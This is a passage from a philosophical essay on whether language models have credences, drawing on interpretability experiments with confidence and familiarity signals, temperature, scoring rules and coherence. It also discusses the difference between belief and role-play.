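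Che and Li found a similar result for the known-name feature by asking about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activity at the name from the common-name question into the rare-name question produced 10.6 points of that gain, but copying only the known-name feature produced none.

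They also paired questions about familiar names with similar questions about unfamiliar ones and swapped a feature's value between them. This tested whether the value from an unfamiliar name makes the model decline a question about a familiar one, and whether the value from a familiar name stops it from declining a question about an unfamiliar one. Besides single features, they tested a *direction* in each of two models, meaning the average difference in activity between familiar and unfamiliar names. For comparison, they ran the same test on a set of 147 features for singular and plural subjects in Pythia-70M, a very small model.

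| What the researchers exchanged | Share of the normal difference that inserting the value produced | Share that replacing the value removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Singular and plural features, Pythia-70M | 95% | 95% |

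Llama normally declined questions about unfamiliar names about 45 percentage points more often than questions about familiar ones. Inserting the direction's unfamiliar value into questions about familiar names raised the rate of declining by about 40 points, or 89% of that difference. Replacing that value in questions about unfamiliar names lowered the rate by only about 3 points, or 7%. The direction is therefore almost enough to make Llama decline as often as it does for unfamiliar names, but Llama hardly depends on it at that place.

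A likely reason is that other parts of the model carry the same information. If an aircraft has two fuel sensors and either can trigger a warning, the warning still works when one is disconnected, although the aircraft uses both. Failing Harding's second test therefore does not prove that a model ignores a state. The exchange can give a clear positive result, as it did for grammar, but it gave none for the two name features, even though steering with them had impressive effects.

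### Altering confidence in an answer

A model can know a name and still be unsure of the answer to a question about it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. For every model, the probability it gave its chosen answer in the first round helped predict whether it would abstain in the second. For GPT-4o, this probability predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its recalibrated confidence was about 77%.

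To test whether confidence causes abstention, researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. They took the model's average activity on questions where its confidence was high and subtracted the average where it was low. They then added this difference to the model's activity or subtracted it.

| Steering | Questions on which the model abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
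| None | 28.2% | not compared here |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

The added activity was at most 6% of the size of the model's normal activity, so this steering was far gentler than the kind Che and Li criticised. But the researchers had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, and widening that gap is nearly the same as making the model less likely to abstain. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, but because the model picks its most probable option, that shift is largely the same as abstaining less.

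The experiment therefore shows that this internal activity controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the activity is about the chance of being right. Another reason for caution is that when steering made the model abstain on two thirds of the questions, its remaining answers were only 5.5 points more accurate than when it answered nearly everything.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced the confidence that a model states in words. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the model's own answer and asked it to choose a confidence label. The important activity was at the line break just after the answer, before the model had read any request for confidence. When the researchers replaced this activity with activity from a question on which the model was less confident, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer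 in the prompt were unchanged. Activity from a question on which it was more confident raised its stated confidence. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no consistent effect, so the activity was not merely carrying over the content of the other answer.

The objection about extreme values applies less to this result because the replacement activity came from ordinary questions. The experiment also confirms that probes are not enough to show that the model uses a state. A probe could read confidence from the activity one token after the line break, but steering there had no effect on what the model stated.

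Stated confidence is also largely separate from the probabilities that produced the answer. Activity at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the token probabilities accounted for only 10%. The model computes the probability of an answer's first token from the activity just before the answer, and altering that activity had no effect on the model's later stated confidence.

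It is still uncertain what this internal signal is about. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence, then later choose whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in ranking score. In models that answered without written reasoning, token probabilities predicted the decision and correctness about equally well.

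The internal activity of Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. Just after the answer, before the text mentioned abstaining, a probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with a ranking score of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran then steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that did not overlap with the direction for token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained.

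The signal may be a readiness to stand by an answer, closer to an intention than to an estimate, but its weak connection with correctness is not enough to show this. A state can be about something and still usually be wrong, like the predator alarm. If training connected low values of the signal to abstaining because the withheld answers would have been wrong, the signal could be about correctness and often mistaken. If training rewarded caution because judges liked cautious answers, there is less reason to think the signal is about correctness at all. Kumaran's experiments do not show which kind of training produced it.

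Harding's third test would help show whether the signal can be wrong about correctness. A researcher would take false answers that the model gives rather than withholds, lower the signal to a value it normally has on doubtful questions, and check whether the model then withholds them. The model should still give true answers where the signal was already right. Making it abstain more often on all kinds of questions is not enough, because a general tendency to abstain would have the same effect.

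### Whether sampling counts as use

These experiments concern states inside a model. The model's computation ends with next-token probabilities, which a separate *sampling* step uses to choose a token. Sampling usually picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so if "True" has a probability of 70%, the program writes "True" in about 70 of 100 runs. Harding treats the probabilities as the system's output, which puts the step that uses them outside the system, but whether a probability represents anything should not depend on where we draw this boundary.

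A consumer in Millikan's sense does its job better when the state it responds to is right, but the sampling step works equally well whether or not the probabilities are right. If "True" should have had 50% instead of 70%, a program that writes it 70% of the time is still sampling correctly. Some programs always choose the most probable token, so 51% and 99% have the same effect. The next step receives the chosen token but not its probability, so any later computation that depends on the model's earlier confidence has to use other internal activity, such as the activity at the line break.

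One could instead treat the whole text-producing program as the consumer, since it produces realistic text only if its probabilities are close to the frequencies in human writing. The probabilities would then be, at most, about text. This also does not explain how pretraining set the probabilities, because pretraining calculates the loss directly from them and does not need to sample text.

Post-training does involve sampling when developers reward answers that the model has generated. But, as in the biased coin example, rewarding correct answers does not favour probabilities that match frequencies. A probability trained this way is more like an instruction to produce a token at a certain rate than an estimate. An instruction can be bad without being false, just as a thermostat setting of 20 °C is not a false statement about a cold room.

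A developer could change this by adding a program that shows an answer when its probability is above 90% and otherwise looks the answer up. The program would do better when answers with high probabilities were true, and it would fail when a false answer had a probability of 95%. It would be a consumer of the probability, as the device that controls the air conditioning is a consumer of the signal from the float.

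## From a probability that can be wrong to a credence

A program that shows only answers with a probability above 90% will sometimes show a false one. A single false answer does not show that its probability was wrong, because about one in twenty of the answers given 95% should be false. Similarly, no single fact refutes a probability of 70% that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. But a credence is a representation, so it must be possible for one to be wrong, and we need to explain what that would mean for a single number.

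### What error could be for a single probability

One answer is that 70% is a claim about a frequency or a chance. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, a founding essay on degrees of belief, says that people who put the probability of recovering from smallpox at three quarters mean that three quarters of smallpox patients recover. Their claim is false if only half recover. Similarly, the claim that a coin has a 70% probability of landing heads is false if it lands heads 60% of the time, whatever the result of the next toss. This answer is harder to apply to Fincher, who either directed the film or did not. The claim would have to be about a class of questions, which somebody would have to specify.

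Another answer is that 70% is the strength of an attitude. The belief is just that Fincher directed the film, and the number measures how strongly one holds it. This differs from believing a claim about chance. A gambler can be certain that a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads and therefore be 70% sure that it will land heads on the next toss.

A credence is more or less accurate rather than true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that the ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one, and that the usual measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance from that ideal. A credence of 0.7 therefore has an inaccuracy of 0.3² = 0.09 if the proposition is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false.

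If inaccuracy were the plain distance rather than its square, someone who was 70% sure of a claim would expect a credence of q to have an inaccuracy of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest when q is 1, so they would expect to become more accurate by being certain, without any new evidence. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it gives them no such reason to change their credence.

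Philosophers still dispute what such a measure should reward. The flag of Suriname has one star. Suppose one person is sure it has two, and another is split evenly between two and three. The squared errors for one, two and three stars add up to 2 for the first person and 1.5 for the second. Graham Oddie objects that the first person should do better, because two is closer to the truth than three.

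The remaining answer is that only a run of probabilities can be wrong, by being miscalibrated. John Morrison argued for a related view in 2016. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, he held that perceptual experiences assign degrees of confidence, and that this implies they can't be objectively accurate or inaccurate.

These answers can disagree about the same 70% probability of heads.

| What the 70% is | The coin's chance of heads is 70%, and it lands tails | The coin's chance of heads is 60%, and it lands heads |
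|---|---|---|
| A claim about the chance | True | False |
| An attitude to the proposition that it will land heads | Inaccuracy of 0.49 | Inaccuracy of 0.09 |
| Part of a run that can be miscalibrated | One toss does not settle it | One toss does not settle it |

An instrument with printed percentages can meet the first and last of these standards. The "83% empty" label on the relabelled fuel gauge gives a frequency and can be false, and the dial's readings as a whole can be calibrated or miscalibrated.

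We can also compute the inaccuracy of each reading. Over the 1,000 occasions in the earlier example, the average inaccuracy is 0.043 for the dial marked "83%" and "1.3%" and 0.16 for the dial marked "20%" everywhere. Both dials are calibrated, so the score reflects a difference in information that calibration does not. But the score requires only a number and a proposition, and a dial supplies both without being 83% sure of anything. A number can therefore be open to error in any of these ways without being a credence.

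### Three claims about models' credences

Keeling and Street ask whether the numbers that researchers report for language models are credences, and defend three claims. One is that researchers generally mean it literally when they say a model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Such statements look like descriptions of the model's confidence, and researchers support them with measurements. Keeling and Street also reject two other interpretations of these statements.

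- The statements might be shorthand for next-token probabilities. But researchers attribute confidence about films and many other subjects, and not only about which token comes next.
- They might be shorthand for useful numbers that one can extract from a model. But many of the researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if they think there is a difference between producing good numbers and having the confidence that the numbers express.

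This argument concerns what researchers mean, and they could mean it literally and be mistaken.

The next claim is that models plausibly have credences, though nobody has shown that they do. Keeling and Street mean the same kind of credences that people have. They assume that a state's role is what makes it a credence, so a computer could have one as well as a brain. They disregard models' reports about themselves, because a system trained to reproduce human language would produce such reports whether or not it had credences.

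Keeling and Street find more promise in an argument from the best explanation. Some models can move through a simulated environment by typing commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes of a model's internal activity can also predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This suggests that models have some kind of attitude to propositions, but Keeling and Street point out that desires could produce the same result if their strength correlated with truth. A state that separates true statements from false ones also need not come in degrees. Later experiments that altered internal confidence signals give better evidence that such signals affect behaviour, but they do not establish whether the signals are about correctness.

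Finally, they claim that even if models have credences, current methods may fail to measure them. A model asked how confident it is may answer "75%" once and "90%" the next time, because its answers are sampled randomly. Researchers can address this by asking many times and counting the answers, but the counts depend on settings that the user chooses. Next-token probabilities also depend on one of those settings, and they apply to tokens, whereas credences apply to propositions.

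### Temperature as a change of scale

The setting that affects both methods is the *temperature*, T. The last step of a model's computation, called softmax, divides the score xₖ of each token k by T before turning the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

With T = 1, this is the calculation described earlier, in which "True" has a score 0.85 higher than "False" and so gets a probability of 70%. Other temperatures give different probabilities from the same scores.

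| Temperature | "True" | "False" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 15% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |

Changing the temperature does not alter the model's parameters or scores. It is like relabelling a dial, since anyone who knows the setting can convert 85% back into 70%. If a credence belongs to the model, it should not change when a user adjusts the temperature.

There may still be something to measure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares degrees of belief to mass. The mass of a piece of iron may be 2 in kilograms, 2,000 in grams and about 4.4 in pounds, but it is the same mass. The comparison helps only if something fixes the scale for credences, as the word "kilograms" does for mass. Ramsey found it easy to fix three points: 1 for full belief in a proposition, 0 for full belief in its denial, and ½ for equal belief in both. He found it harder to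 say what being two-thirds certain means, and concluded that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until one says how to measure it. With two options, changing a language model's temperature leaves probabilities of 0, ½ and 1 the same but changes all the others.

Keeling and Street reply that the temperature used in training, usually 1, is not arbitrary. Training adjusted the parameters to make the probabilities at that temperature fit the text. This is a good reason to take the 70% as the model's estimate of how the text continues, but a weaker reason to take it as a credence. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives 85% to each answer in a class, but only 70% of those answers are true. Setting T to 2 would lower the 85% to about 70% and make the probabilities calibrated. On Keeling and Street's view, 85% is still the undistorted number and the model is overconfident. So the number that best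 reflects a credence may not be the most useful one.

Sampling methods raise a similar problem. In *top-p* sampling, the program chooses only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 60% and "True" has a probability of 70%, the program writes "True" every time, and a researcher who measured confidence by counting answers would get 100%. Keeling and Street recommend sampling from all tokens, so that the counts match the model's probabilities. Even then, they see no established reason to think the counts reveal a credence.

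Nakkiran and colleagues' proposed explanation of calibration gives part of a reason, because it implies that a model can often estimate in advance how likely it is to give each answer. But the model can do this without having identified the correct answer. Similarly, a person could predict perfectly how often they would say "Fincher" without having a view about who directed the film.

Changing the temperature also affects what the program does, whereas relabelling a gauge has no effect on the car. Lowering the temperature makes the program write "True" more often. It keeps single tokens in the same order of probability, but it can change which answer is most likely when answers have several wordings. Suppose one answer has a single wording with a probability of 40%, and another has three wordings with 20% each, for a total of 60%. Setting T to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the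 results to add up to 100%, which gives the first answer 57% and the second 43%.

### From tokens to propositions

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and different sentences can express the same one. In answer to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", "Yes", "Sure" and "Absolutely" can all affirm that he did. Getting a credence from next-token probabilities requires a rule that connects them, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. Suppose that after this question a model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, other affirmative tokens 15%, "No" and its equivalents 15%, "probably" 12%, and irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" 8%.

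| Rule for the credence | Result | Keeling and Street's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 50% | It ignores other ways of saying yes |
| Add up all affirmative tokens | 65% | Affirmations and denials do not add up to 100%, because irrelevant tokens take a share |
| Divide affirmations by affirmations plus denials | 81% | It ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition |

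A rule that included "probably" would have to combine two scales, the probability of the word and the degree of confidence the word expresses. It would also have to handle different wordings of the question, which can produce different probabilities. Even in the human case, according to *Probability and Propositions*, philosophers have studied what probabilities are much more than what probabilities are assigned to.

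Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that wording can have this effect even on a model that predicts text perfectly. Suppose that half the writers in a collection assert a claim and half deny it, and that 70% of those who assert it write formally, but only 30% of those who deny it do. A perfect predictor gives the claim 70% after a formal prompt and 30% after an informal one. Both numbers are accurate for the text, but asking a question formally provides no evidence about the claim. If the numbers were prices for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true, a trader could sell the bet to the model for 70 cents in a formal conversation and buy it back for 30 cents in an informal one. The model would lose 40 cents whether or not the claim was true, and more text of the same kind would not prevent the loss.

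An exact rule may still be too much to demand, since people's words do not reveal their credences by a formula either. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from several answers and also checked how well one stated probability could replace those answers. In the best models, the stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This weakens Keeling and Street's objection to stated confidence, at least for those models and the three kinds of task.

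Smolin and Wilder set their scale by the stated probabilities, so agreement between answers does not determine the scale. In a test that bears on the scale directly, they told models to act if an event's probability was above a third, or to treat a missed event as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet at odds of two to one. These instructions are equivalent for someone who only wants the best average result. Weaker models acted at different thresholds depending on the wording, and often bet only at higher confidence. In the strongest models these differences largely disappeared, and the thresholds came closest to the ones in the instructions.

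The study also makes it harder to say what would have the credence. Keeling and Street presume that a model's credences are in its weights. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. If these numbers express credences, the credences depend on the preceding text as well as on the weights.

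### Whether credences have to be coherent

Credences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. Incoherent credences are less accurate than they need to be. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns 70% to "the claim is supported" and 60% to "the claim is not supported". Lowering these to 55% and 45% reduces the total inaccuracy whether or not the claim is supported.

| Credences | Total inaccuracy if the claim is supported | Total inaccuracy if it is not |
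|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theorem that generalises this result. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case.

Coherence is a standard for good credences, though, not a condition for having them. People's probability judgements are systematically incoherent, yet few would conclude that people have no degrees of belief. The incoherence that Li and colleagues found in two models is therefore weak evidence that the models lack credences. Coherence is also weak evidence that a system has credences. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its denial added up to 100% almost perfectly, but painting "83% empty, 17% not empty" on a dial would achieve the same without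 giving the dial credences.

Coherence counts for more when combined with other evidence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports Herrmann and Levinstein's view that attributing beliefs to a model should depend on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use together, not on a single verbal report. The painted dial is coherent, but the car does not use its reading.

Credences should also respond to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. On science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence was 85% without evidence and 94% with a passage that supported the right answer. With a passage from an unrelated question, it fell to 71%, although irrelevant evidence should leave a credence unchanged. This test too excludes only some instruments. It excludes a printed rainfall table, which does not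 respond to evidence, but not a working fuel gauge, which responds to the fuel.

### What the instrument argument establishes

The example of the relabelled gauge is enough to prove the instrument argument's conclusion that calibration alone does not show that a model has credences. The proof works under any theory of credences in which gauges have none.

A gauge could become calibrated without anybody counting, and it would still not believe anything. One could build it to check the tank after each reading, keep counts and update the labels on its dial. Pretraining adjusts a language model's probabilities to match frequencies in a comparable way. The example is a reply to the objection that instruments, unlike language models, depend on people for their calibration.

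A better objection is that a rainfall table covers the days of the year, while a model can give calibrated probabilities for questions that nobody has listed in advance. No table could hold an entry for every such question, so the model must work out its probabilities from something more general. This is a reason to think that the model has internal states with content, but not yet that its probabilities are strengths of belief, since a system can also use content to predict what people will write.

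The argument does not show that models lack credences, since some human forecasters are calibrated and still have credences. Miscalibration does not show that models lack them either, because overconfident people have credences too.

The argument also leaves open whether calibration is evidence that a model has credences, since a fact can support a conclusion without proving it. Suppose we start out 50% sure that a model has credences, and think it would be calibrated with a probability of 90% if it had them and 30% if it did not. On learning that it is calibrated, we should become 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75% sure. But if training would make the model calibrated with a probability of 90% in either case, we should stay 50% sure.

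For models with only pretraining, the second supposition is closer to the truth. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues tested is based on the loss and does not mention belief. Calibration would be better evidence of belief where training does not predict it. For example, a model might state well-calibrated probabilities on unfamiliar subjects without having been rewarded for doing so. Even then, one would have to rule out that the model was imitating how careful people express doubt.

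### Content that falls short of belief

A state can be about a proposition, and be wrong about it, without being a belief. People can suppose something for the sake of argument, imagine it or hope for it without believing it. An actor who says that the castle is on fire says something definite and false, but has not made a mistake. Likewise, a model's probability of 70% could be about who directed a film without being a degree of belief.

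Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested how well models understand this difference. They used sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which could be true but nobody can sensibly assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained the absurdity by arguing that a person who asserts something implies that they believe it. If a pupil reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second half as a comment, the absurdity disappears. The 12 models mostly recognised this. When they reasoned before answering, they accepted such sentences 53 percentage points more often if the speaker was reading aloud, but accepted ordinary sentences only 6 points more often.

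However, the models' judgements did not seem to come from thinking about what the speaker believed. Zheng and colleagues described a speaker who had evidence that something was true but believed it was false. When asked what to say in that speaker's position, the models said that it was false. When asked who might utter the absurd sentence, they included the same speaker. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The experiment concerned imaginary speakers, so it does not show that the models' own assertions are not backed by beliefs. But it does give us less reason to infer that a model is 70% sure from its fluent use of "I am 70% sure".

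Whether content and belief still differ once a model behaves consistently depends on what belief is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes two views. On the first, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. On the second, the system must also have an internal structure that reflects the proposition believed, such as a sentence in an internal language.

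Dennett's view does not have to attribute beliefs to gauges. Suppose a car switches off its air conditioning when its fuel float is low. We could predict this by saying the car believes it is short of fuel and wants to save some, but a wiring diagram predicts it just as well. When a capable model answers 16 kinds of request about the same patient, it is much simpler to predict its answers from a single degree of belief than from a description of billions of parameters. On this view, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence of belief, and the instrument argument does not apply to them because they do not depend on calibration.

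Even on Dennett's view, role-play makes the evidence harder to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If a prompt introduces a believer in a flat Earth, a model might state a 95% probability that the Earth is flat, and even bet accordingly. That single probability would then predict all its answers within the conversation. Someone who thinks belief requires a particular internal structure can call this pretence, but someone who relies on prediction has to look at other conversations to decide whether the model's belief has changed or it is only playing a part.
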